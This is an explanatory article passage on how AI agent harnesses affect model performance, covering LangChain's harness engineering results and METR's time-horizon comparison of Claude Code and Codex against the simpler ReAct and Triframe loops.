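Changes to a harness can also help a model that its maker specialized for a different harness. LangChain reports that the harness changes that moved its agent into the top five raised GPT-5.2-Codex from 52.8% to 66.5% on version 2.0. It compares a mismatch between model and harness to a difference in dialect, and its software now stores separate prompts and tool descriptions for each model. But *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) also stresses self-verification, which could help almost any model, so not all of the gain is evidence of fit.

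### Simple loops against makers' harnesses

METR's comparison used a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the one rated highest.

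To see how much the results depended on chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Earlier tests with other Claude models and with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major advantage for the makers' harnesses.

The model makers' harnesses may have been at some disadvantage. People mostly use them interactively, while METR's agents worked alone, and METR describes its own adaptations of them as rough. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version specialized for Codex. The token limit was probably not the problem, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result.

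In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR hadn't optimized either harness for a model family, although it first developed Triframe for an older OpenAI model. If the difference is real, a model can fit one harness better than another even with little or no shared history with either.

These harmless swaps are evidence against a close fit between strong models and their makers' harnesses. They are much weaker evidence that a harness does none of the reasoning, because every harness in the comparison still ran the agent's commands and returned the results. To test whether that matters, researchers would have to remove it, for example by letting the agent write programs but never run them.
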